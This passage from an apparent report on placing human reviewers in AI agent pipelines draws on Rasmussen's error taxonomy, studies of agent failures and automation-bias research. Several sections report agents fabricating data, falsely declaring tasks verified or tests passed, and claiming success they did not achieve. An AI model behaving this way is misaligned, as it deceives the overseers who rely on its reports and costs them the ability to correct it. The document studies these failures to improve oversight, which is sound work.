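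Cummings's conditions for the lower levels have lasted better. Copying an account number from a blurred scan is skill-based for a person, but by her conditions it is a poor candidate for full automation, because the input is unreliable and the agent may get no signal that it has misread a digit. She gave a similar warning about route planning, which is largely rule-based but can produce an unusable route if the program has no information about an accident. For steps like these, uncertainty about the input is a better reason for a check than the level.

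### Sorting the machine's failures

The taxonomy can also describe a machine's behaviour. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) assigns sensing and continuous control, as in an autopilot, to the skill level, and conditions that trigger a programmed action to the rule level.

Van Paassen and colleagues' main example is MCAS, a Boeing 737 MAX system meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. The original version acted when a sensor reading indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, MCAS followed this rule on a false sensor reading. A person watching the same signal would have seen the aircraft accelerate and climb normally, and could have worked out that the sensor had failed. This takes an understanding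 of how aircraft fly, so they leave the knowledge-based level to the humans who design and operate the system.

They argued that AI applications at the time needed only the skill and rule levels, because AI was not really aware of its context and goals. Their examples came from aircraft and self-driving cars. Those two levels are not enough for a language-model agent that can read the purpose of a refund policy and reason about whether a late delivery changes the case.

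Their four classes of failure are still useful, and all of them could occur with the refund agent. A basic failure is a fault in a component, such as a scanner that garbles the claim. In a design failure, the system works as built but the designers didn't foresee the situation, as with the 30-day limit and the late heater. A coordination failure occurs when people can't see, understand or control what the automation is doing, for example when a reviewer gets the agent's summary without the delivery date.

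Systemic failures come from interactions among several parts. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor also affected the captain's speed and altitude readings and set off other alarms, so the pilots had several problems to diagnose at once. In the refund pipeline, the agent, the automatic check and the reviewer's screen might all use the same incorrect order record, so their information would match but be wrong.

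Basic and design failures correspond roughly to Rasmussen's skill-based and rule-based errors. Coordination and systemic failures occur in the connections between parts, so an engineer who labels each step separately could miss them.

### Agreement between raters

Few studies have directly tested whether people agree when they sort errors into Rasmussen's three kinds. In one, Haar (2013) wrote a decision scheme for classifying the problems people have when using a product, and three raters applied it. The results were not enough to show that the scheme was reliable. Haar found no systematic flaw in it and suggested that the raters had too little information about the problems.

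There is more evidence on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which investigators use to classify the causes of accidents. It has 19 categories in four tiers. The tier for unsafe acts includes skill-based errors and decision errors. Decision errors are close to what Reason calls mistakes, but HFACS does not divide them into rule-based and knowledge-based categories.

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals who had just attended a two-day training course to classify 95 causes from real accident and incident reports. Ergai measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By the usual standard, values of 0.80 or higher are reliable, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 are only tentatively reliable.

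Alpha was 0.79 for the four tiers and 0.67 for the 19 categories, but 0.56 for skill-based errors and 0.46 for decision errors, the lowest of any category. Most coders could see that someone had committed an unsafe act, but some could not tell how much conscious thought the act had required. Rasmussen's levels depend on the same judgement. Coders also disagreed about other boundaries. When a forklift tipped over because the driver had underestimated a container's weight, 73% of coders called it a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. Fifty-nine of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later and, on average, chose the same category as before 78% of the time.

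Ergai's coders had classroom training and received each cause as a ready-made statement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011) found low consensus among both military air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. According to Ergai, Olsen's coders had trained themselves from a workbook, and agreement on categories was 36.1% among the controllers and 34.5% among the specialists. Each group had only three or four members, but the specialists' expertise evidently didn't prevent low agreement.

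Researchers dispute how serious these disagreements are. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that eight of the 14 had not specifically examined reliability, and that five of the other six had found the system unreliable. The Air Force had already stopped using the military version of HFACS to code its less serious ground accidents for this reason. In a published reply, Shappell, who helped develop HFACS, blamed the reliability problems on the 147 finer codes that the Defense Department had added to the original categories.

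### The case for a rough sorting

Placing reviewers requires fewer categories than investigating an accident, and people agree more often when the categories are broad. When eight clinicians tested the trauma form, Curtis and colleagues found average agreement of 86% on the broadest categories of contributing factors and 63% on the finest. They did not report agreement on the skill, rule and knowledge labels separately.

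Sorting the steps can also be useful before people agree on the labels. Human Reliability, a consultancy, recommends the taxonomy for identifying which errors are likely in different parts of a task. An engineer who asks what a slip or a wrong plan would look like at each step may notice a missing check.

Some agent designs already rely on a rough sorting. Luo and Leon-Garcia would let routine work proceed within limits that developers declare in advance, and make human review available where judgement materially affects safety or usefulness. The agent can also request human input when it is uncertain, and a coordinating program decides whether to pass the request on. This would help with the late heater, because a claim that began as routine could still reach a reviewer, provided the software recognised that it needed judgement.

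In a closely related test by Rhodes, four language models from three companies labelled 832 conditions as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. The conditions came from six sets of rules and instructions. On clear cases, their agreement was between 0.92 and 0.99 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement. On text from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

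The models tended to make the same error on the rules of a working AI agent. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement, the four models wrongly labelled between 29% and 71% as checkable, and a newer reasoning model wrongly labelled 92%. The sample is small, and the reference labels also came from a language model. Still, this error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a case never reaches a reviewer if the software treats a judgement as a routine check.

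A longer labelling guide may not solve this. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with worked examples, they agreed with each other more often, but their accuracy fell from 88.8% to 57.7%. Two engineers who follow the same detailed guide could also agree on the wrong label.

Rhodes instead proposes writing the check and testing it before accepting that a condition is checkable. The check must read data that the agent can't alter, respond when someone changes that data, and give the same result when the record is reworded. For example, a check that reads the refund agent's own note saying "delivery date confirmed" would fail the first requirement, while one that reads the courier's record could pass. These requirements exclude some conditions that software could check, so people would have more to review. An engineering team could still use the method to settle a disputed label,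 by trying to write the check and keeping a reviewer at the step if the check doesn't meet the requirements.

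## At which kind of step do AI agents go wrong?

AI agents' failures start more often with a wrong decision or a false belief than with a mistyped value, which favours reviewing the steps that call for judgement. But many of the false beliefs arise at steps a person would find routine, such as moving to the right folder, and they often go unnoticed until late in the run. Models also still fail at some visual tasks that almost anyone can do.

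### Tracing 95 failures to their origin

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the point where each first went wrong. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. The other seven came from MAD, which also covers programming.

For each run, an annotator read the whole log and looked for the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. The annotator noted the step where it occurred, how later steps reused it, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and whether any agent reacted. The symptom was the step where the agents gave their wrong answer, or the end of the run if they gave no answer.

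Of the 95 failures, 40 (42%) began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. Another 25 (26%) began with a fabrication, in which an agent asserted a fact or lookup result it had never obtained, or gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real password or file path. Misread or dropped observations started 10 (11%). The other 20 began with garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tools, defective instructions and, in one run, the external environment.

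Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated the logs, with a separate copy reading each one. No person checked a sample of its work, but Who&When already included human labels for the step whose correction would have avoided each failure. The step Claude marked as the origin was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption and the human-labelled step merely acted on it.

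This agreement gives some reassurance about where the errors entered, but not about what kind they were. Wang and colleagues found the kind of error hardest to label and would not be surprised if a human check changed some of those labels. They also cite a test in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs.

The shares also depend heavily on the system. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager agent assembles a group of expert agents, but only 7% in Magentic-One, where one agent directs a fixed team. Both collections of failures date from 2025, so the agents are well behind those of late 2026. More than half of the Magentic-One runs ended because a content filter stopped the directing agent, which left the agents no further chance to correct their errors. The surrounding software then issued an answer that no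 agent had produced.

### Early errors and late symptoms

In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The median gap between an error and its symptom was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run. Misread observations had the longest median gap, at 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for fabrications.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

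*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar delay in coding agents. The study covered 1,794 runs in which seven models from 2025 carried out computing tasks by typing commands, and 1,184 of those runs failed. A language model drafted the annotations, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label, so this evidence is firmer than Claude's annotation alone.

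In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had reached the point after which the agent never recovered. The median first visible sign came at about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In 39% of the failures, the agent passed the point of no recovery at the same step as the decisive error, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. A reviewer who checked the work every ten steps would therefore often be too late to save the run, but still in time to stop the agent from delivering the result.

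In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website inside an existing project. At step 2 it tried to move into the project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to record the finished files and got an error because it was not in a project.

Researchers define the origin of a failure in different ways, so these step counts are not strictly comparable. Zhao and colleagues marked the error that, in hindsight, determined the outcome. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of diagnosing agent failures, uses the first failure in the causal chain that the agent does not recover from. Wang and colleagues would go back further, to a mistaken assumption in the plan, even if the agent did not act on it until later.

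More recent agents show the same delay. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 619 failures by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long desktop tasks across several applications. Graduate students in AI marked the root causes. Errors in planning, perception and judging when to stop took a median of 17 steps to surface, and 60% surfaced only at the last step.

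In one task, an agent had to audit a person's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges. The made-up charges then went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

The refund agent could carry an error forward in the same way. Suppose it misreads the delivery date on a scanned courier slip, applies the policy correctly to the wrong date, and prepares a clear summary for the clerk who reviews exceptional cases. The judgement will look sensible to the clerk, who can discover the error only if the screen also shows the slip.

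### What human review might have reached

Claude also judged which kinds of check would have detected each error in Wang and colleagues' sample and been able to act on it. It could list several for each run and marked one as the most direct. It listed human review for 31 runs (33%) but never marked it as the most direct check.

In 70 runs (74%), the list of checks included an independent model that read the evidence the agents had not used. In 64 (67%), it included a statement of the task's goal, limits and permissions, fixed before the work began. Claude most often chose a record of where each stored fact came from as the most direct check, doing so in 20 runs. Most of those runs began with fabrications, which a rule against storing any fact without a source would have rejected.

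These figures are judgements based on logs, and nobody tested the checks by rerunning the agents with them in place. The figure for people may also be low because the runs included no human reviewers and changed no shared or outside system, so they offered few natural occasions for a person to approve a payment or a message. Wang and colleagues also assumed a human reviewer who reads a packet of proposed effects and evidence and can then veto the action or pass it on. A person with the full log could in principle use the same evidence as the independent model, but reading it would take much longer.

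The result still weakens the case for relying on a single human checkpoint. Even if every listed check had worked, human review would not have affected 64 of the 95 failures.

Early review also works better when the reviewer knows the task's requirements. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the opening part of each of 600 runs and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. It identified 18.2% of the lost runs when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. The increase was especially large for runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%. The model flagged fewer than one in ten failures before the run became unrecoverable, though a person might do better.

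### Steps that people find easy

The proposal gives little human attention to steps that people do without much thought, but models can fail at these too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them.

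The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. All five had solved every group of variants at least once, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the test. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

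The failure rates overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The questions also stand alone, so a model cannot correct its answer after a bad result, as an agent often can.

Other tests suggest that the remaining weakness is mainly visual. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used puzzles that require scanning an image or tracing a path through it, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six models, scored 10.6%. On everyday text questions, the gap has narrowed or closed. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine non-specialists, and its team has struck out an earlier statement that this baseline beat every model tested.

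The refund agent should therefore have little trouble reading an account number from a typed web form, but may still misread one from a blurred scan.

Even a small error rate at easy steps matters in a long run. If a run has *N* necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is

*p*<sup>*N*</sup>.

Wang and colleagues calculate that if each step independently has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. Real runs do not follow this calculation exactly, because agents correct some errors and one error can make the next more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error.

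### Fitting the errors to Rasmussen's levels

None of these studies sorted errors by Rasmussen's levels. The table matches the main classes of error to the nearest level and gives the reason each match is uncertain.

| Study | Class of error | Share of failures | Nearest level | Why the fit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong decision | 42% | Rule-based or knowledge-based | The class does not distinguish choices that a rule covered from those that needed reasoning |
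| Wang and colleagues | Fabrication | 26% | Unclear | It could be a forgotten step, a bad plan or a deliberate shortcut |
| Wang and colleagues | Misread or dropped observation | 11% | Skill-based | An agent can also misread a result because it has misunderstood the task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Unverified assumption | 30.7% | Knowledge-based | One routine command would sometimes have exposed it |
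| Zhao and colleagues | Missing knowledge | 24.0% | Knowledge-based | The agent may have lacked a simple rule or fact |
| Zhao and colleagues | Neglected requirement | 14.9% | Skill-based | The class combines forgetting a requirement with ignoring it |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong click, typing or choice of control | 19.1% | Skill-based | Choosing a control with the wrong function may reflect a misunderstanding |
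| Hu and colleagues | Stopping too early or running out of steps | 23.5% | None | Running out of steps is an outcome with many possible causes |

Fabrication is the hardest kind of failure to classify. Suppose the refund agent writes that the courier confirmed delivery on 12 March, but it never opened the courier's record. A clerk who did this might have meant to check the record and forgotten, which would be a lapse. Another might have wrongly believed that the order record was enough, which would be a mistake. A third might have known that the check was necessary and made up the date. Reason put such deliberate rule-breaking in a separate category, violations. The sentence in the file would be the same in all three cases. An agent's log may contain some written reasoning, but this doesn't reliably show why the model produced the date.

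The result depends on whether fabrications count as mistakes. If they do, 65 of the 95 failures in Wang and colleagues' study (68%) began with a mistake, either a decision error or a fabrication, and the evidence seems to favour the proposal. If fabrications count as slips or lapses instead, only 40 failures (42%) began with a mistake, and some of those 40 must have been rule-based.

The three studies also put fabrication at different points in a failure. Hu and colleagues class made-up data as a planning error, and it was the root cause in 9.1% of the failures they studied. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, but 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery, so they treat fabrication as a response to failure, not its cause. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of fabrication. Wang and colleagues count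 any invented fact or lookup, while Zhao and colleagues count false claims that the work succeeded.

A handoff between agents can leave it unclear whose error to classify. Wang and colleagues describe a coding system in which one agent ran a test that opened a window on the screen and so could not finish without a person. The agent reported that the problem was solved, but ended by saying that the output was "just an example". The planning agent declared that the solution had passed its test and ended the task. The planner appears to have made both a lapse, in overlooking the report's last line, and a mistake, in deciding to finish.

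Hu and colleagues use the term "perception" broadly. It was the largest class in their study, at 36.1% of failures, but misreading a visible detail accounted for only 5.8%. The rest included misjudging how much of the task was done, misunderstanding the state of an application, and taking actions that had no useful effect. One agent looked at an idle command window, concluded that a command was still running, and waited 96 times. Most of these errors differ from the visual errors that Kelly and colleagues measured.

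### Do harmful errors gather at knowledge-based steps?

The best support for the proposal comes from the errors that agents fail to correct. Hu and colleagues restarted each of their 619 failed runs immediately after the error and let the same model continue. The model recovered in 48 runs, 33 of them after execution errors, such as a wrong click, and none after a planning error. As with Allwood's students, flawed plans are therefore likely to be over-represented in the work that reaches a reviewer after self-correction.

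However, an agent can make what looks like a knowledge-based mistake at a step that is not knowledge-based. The coding agent that failed to enter the project folder misunderstood its situation, but moving between folders is routine for any programmer. Another agent in the same study had to create a shared folder. It found that `sudo`, a program for running commands with administrator rights, was missing from the computer, concluded that it lacked permission, and created the folder in the wrong place. An engineer who labelled these pipelines in advance would probably have called both steps skill-based or rule-based and put no reviewer there.

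This distinction weakens the proposal more than the doubtful labels do. Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting information they already had, or acting before checking it. These errors were the largest group for most of the 21 combinations of model and agent software. They can happen wherever an agent reads something, so a checkpoint at the planning stage will catch only those that have already affected the plan.

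The studies are even less informative about harm, because they count a run as a failure if the final answer or state is wrong, whether the consequences would be trivial or serious. Some serious errors happen at the simplest steps. Wang and colleagues cite a test called UndoBench, in which a plain retry after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. For the refund agent, that would mean paying a customer twice, at a step a clerk does without thinking. Software can prevent much of this. In LIMBO, another test they cite, attaching an identifying key to every request so that the receiving system could recognise repeats cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. The proposal's automatic check is therefore a good choice for releasing the payment, provided that someone has built it.

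The samples may also leave out many slips, because Hu and colleagues included a task only if the model failed it on all three attempts. An agent that misreads an account number one time in a hundred would almost never fail all three, but it could still regularly send refunds to the wrong people. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure this kind of inconsistency.

Finally, for agents as for people, the kind of step with the most errors may not be the kind with the highest error rate, and none of these studies reports how many steps of each kind the agents took. Suppose the refund agent reads 1,000 account numbers a day and gets 1% wrong, and judges 50 exceptional claims and gets 10% wrong. Each claim is ten times as likely to contain an error as each account number, but the account numbers account for ten of the 15 errors. If software compares the account numbers with the order record and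 catches nine of the ten errors, most of the remaining errors are in the exceptional claims, as the proposal assumes. If the shop has no second record to compare them with, all ten remain.

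## What does research on automation bias predict about reviewers?

Research on automation predicts that reviewers will miss errors at both routine and difficult steps. At routine steps, errors are rare and the work is repetitive, so reviewers stop looking carefully. At steps that call for judgement, reviewers struggle to reach their own answer, so they tend to accept the agent's. The experiments don't show which problem is worse, but they cast doubt on some popular remedies, including asking reviewers to form their own view first.

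### Missing a problem and following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate refund because the refund agent raised no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a clerk turns down the claim for the late heater because the agent recommended refusal.

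Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. A complacent clerk doesn't open the delivery record. Automation bias can also affect a clerk who opens the record, reads that the heater arrived three weeks late, and still accepts the refusal. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Showing a reviewer the right document therefore doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

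### The founding experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required pressing a button. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

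The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, which participants followed an average of 3.92 times (65%), even though the gauges or map contradicted it.

The aid correctly announced 94% of events, but participants underestimated it, guessing 81% on average. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes was therefore not enough to make people check it, although those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. People who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

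The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the group without it. But a poor reviewer can score well overall. Someone who approves everything from an agent that is right 94% of the time will also be right 94% of the time, but will catch none of the agent's errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested four remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling participants during training that they must verify every instruction, also made no significant difference. Only training that explained errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them helped. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on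 missed events.

The student pairs seem to have done worse than the nurses in simulated double checks, who caught more errors than nurses working alone. This is possibly because the second student also had a page of multiplication problems to do, while the second nurse only had to check. The students were also doing an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake.

Lyell and colleagues used a more realistic task, in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. Some lists came with correct computer alerts, some with none, and some with a wrong alert that flagged a safe medicine and missed the dangerous one. The students could look up any medicine in a reference book built into the system, and were told always to double-check alerts against it.

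| Alerts | Dangerous medicines caught | Safe medicines wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 7% |
| Correct | 92% | 5% |
| Wrong | 22% | 64% |

Students given wrong alerts caught fewer than half as many dangerous medicines as students given no alerts. A reviewer whose software highlights possible problems in an agent's work could also miss errors, because the absence of a highlight can look like evidence that the work is correct.

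### When monitoring declines

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one has been reliable. People then attend to the tasks that seem to need it, which is hard to prevent partly because it is often sensible. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman's group, people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. They missed many more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but noticed nearly all failures when monitoring was their only task.

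Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not remove it. They also argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend largely on where people direct their attention.

A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls works in much the same conditions as the people in the engine experiment. Giving the clerk no other duties might help, but not for long if errors are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this problem, because people can write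 down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People who searched cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

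The formula *p* × *h* × *c* treats the chance of an error and the catch rate as separate quantities, but under the low-prevalence effect the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. At Wolfe's rates, a person who looks at 1,000 images will find 84 targets if there are 100, and 7 if there are 10, so a tenfold drop in targets leads to a twelvefold drop in the number found. As an agent improves, each human review therefore prevents less harm, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers find a smaller share of them.

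Some of these misses are slips. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Participants had got used to answering "no target" and sometimes did so too quickly. Wolfe and colleagues later found correction much less effective in a harder search resembling airport baggage screening. Letting a clerk take back an approval takes little effort and would probably help most where the error is obvious on a second look.

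One of the better arguments for the proposal is the low-prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the earlier refund agent example, about one account number in 1,000 was still wrong after the automatic check, while one exceptional claim in ten was wrong. A reviewer of exceptional claims therefore sees errors far more often and has more reason to stay alert. The exact miss rates for images won't carry over to written claims, but reviewers should still miss a smaller share of the errors in exceptional claims.

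### When the reviewer has no quick answer

Judgement-heavy steps have a different disadvantage because reviewers may be more prone to automation bias there. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed experiments and found that the bias also occurs when people are doing a single task, contrary to the prevailing view that it required multitasking. These single tasks usually involved making a diagnosis when it was hard to verify that the automation was right. Lyell and Coiera associated the bias with the mental effort a decision requires.

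If this is right, relieving reviewers of other duties will not be enough at a knowledge-based step. A clerk who reviews only exceptional refunds still has to reconstruct each case to know whether the agent's answer is sound, which takes much more effort than accepting it. But the evidence is limited. Lyell and Coiera describe the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

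Lyell and colleagues tested this idea more directly in the prescribing experiment. They included six pieces of relevant information in some patient cases and 17 in others, and they interrupted the students during some of the simpler cases. Neither the extra information nor the interruptions significantly affected errors of omission or commission.

However, the extra information did not make the task noticeably harder. With no alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine 46% of the time in the simple cases and 48% in the complex ones. Even for a complicated patient, they could check every medicine by looking it up in the same reference book. A reviewer checking an exceptional refund may have no such reference. The experiment shows that a longer case file need not make automation bias worse, but it did not test what happens when the reviewer has to work out the answer.

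### How much of the decision the agent makes

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled data from 18 experiments to see how human performance changes as automation takes over more of a task. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it can do more or less of the work at each stage.

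More automation improved performance when everything worked, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. It also reduced their awareness of the situation. The harm was most likely when the system selected an action instead of only analysing information. A person who receives only an analysis still has to make the decision, so they have a reason to think about the case.

The refund agent could handle the late heater in three ways. It could set out the purchase date, the delivery date and the relevant clause, and leave the decision to the clerk. It could also add "Recommend: refuse". Or it could refuse automatically unless the clerk objected within ten minutes. The claim needs the same reasoning in each version, so the step gets the same label in the taxonomy. But the meta-analysis predicts that the clerk will be worse at noticing a wrong refusal in the second and third versions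 than in the first.

It also suggests that if the clerk has to make the decision every time, the agent will save the shop less labour than intended. Onnasch and colleagues' experiments also cover people who must take over when automation fails, which demands more than spotting an error, so the size of the effect may be different for reviewers.

### Physicians and an AI that got worse

A more recent trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI had become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, and reduced its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the final block, they deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

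The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. If the AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, each correct answer went against its advice, so the physicians rejected that advice more than half the time. But many did not connect these disagreements with a general decline in the system, a pattern that a company would want its reviewers to report.

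One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they accept advice. It did not improve their performance. In the final block, they classified 52% of the heart sounds correctly, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

This result is surprising because the method should stop the AI's answer from influencing the first judgement. The method may help only if that judgement is good. A physician who is unsure of a heart sound may write down a weak guess and then abandon it when the AI gives a confident answer. The mismatched cues could also have made the first judgement less reliable. Neither possibility explains why the group did worse, and the 13-point gap is weak evidence of harm because the study split 48 physicians between the two conditions.

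The trial weakens the case for having the clerk decide each exceptional refund before seeing the agent's recommendation. Deciding first might still work better for refunds than for heart sounds, since the clerk can reread the file and look for the fact that explains a disagreement. Neely notes that this was a laboratory task involving a single skill, that 38% of the physicians were still in training, and that the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

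### Experts are affected too

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
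|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, so a hospital could not have learned from routine results which group could catch the AI's errors. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating, but they still gave a wrong one in more than half of these cases.

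The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the difference comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. Errors were also much more common than they would be in a working product, making up 30% of the suggestions after the first ten. This could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

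Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced software developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Exceptional cases often fall slightly outside a reviewer's expertise. A clerk with ten years' experience of refunds may know little about customs law, and so may accept the agent's account of it when customs holds a parcel at the border.

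### Where the bias was small

Some people resist automation bias, and some tasks do not produce it. In Skitka's second experiment, 49% of participants noticed all six events that the aid failed to announce. In Parasuraman's engine experiment, complacency nearly vanished when people had nothing else to do. Lyell and colleagues note that only some single-task experiments had found automation bias.

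People can also rely too little on a machine. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made the system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Something similar could happen in a shop if its most conscientious clerk investigated every exceptional claim from scratch and also read the agent's reasoning. The clerk would catch many errors, but the agent would save no time.

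These results are consistent with a reviewer doing well at either kind of step. They suggest that a company should measure its own reviewers' catch rates, since the rates vary so much with both the person and the task. They are less useful for predicting which step will have the higher rate.

### Losing the practice that checking requires

Most of the experiments above lasted hours at most, but Bainbridge was concerned with what happens to people over years. She studied industrial plants that ran automatically, where operators were expected to watch for faults and take over when something went wrong. Her central argument was that automation takes away the practice operators need to do this.

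Skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An operator who used to control a process smoothly by hand becomes clumsy after a long period of watching a machine do it. Knowledge suffers too, because people retrieve it more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for this practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

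Operators also need to know what has just happened. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in suddenly has no such preparation and must decide with very little information. A reviewer who opens an agent's work at step 40 is in a similar position, particularly if the agent made the error at step 7.

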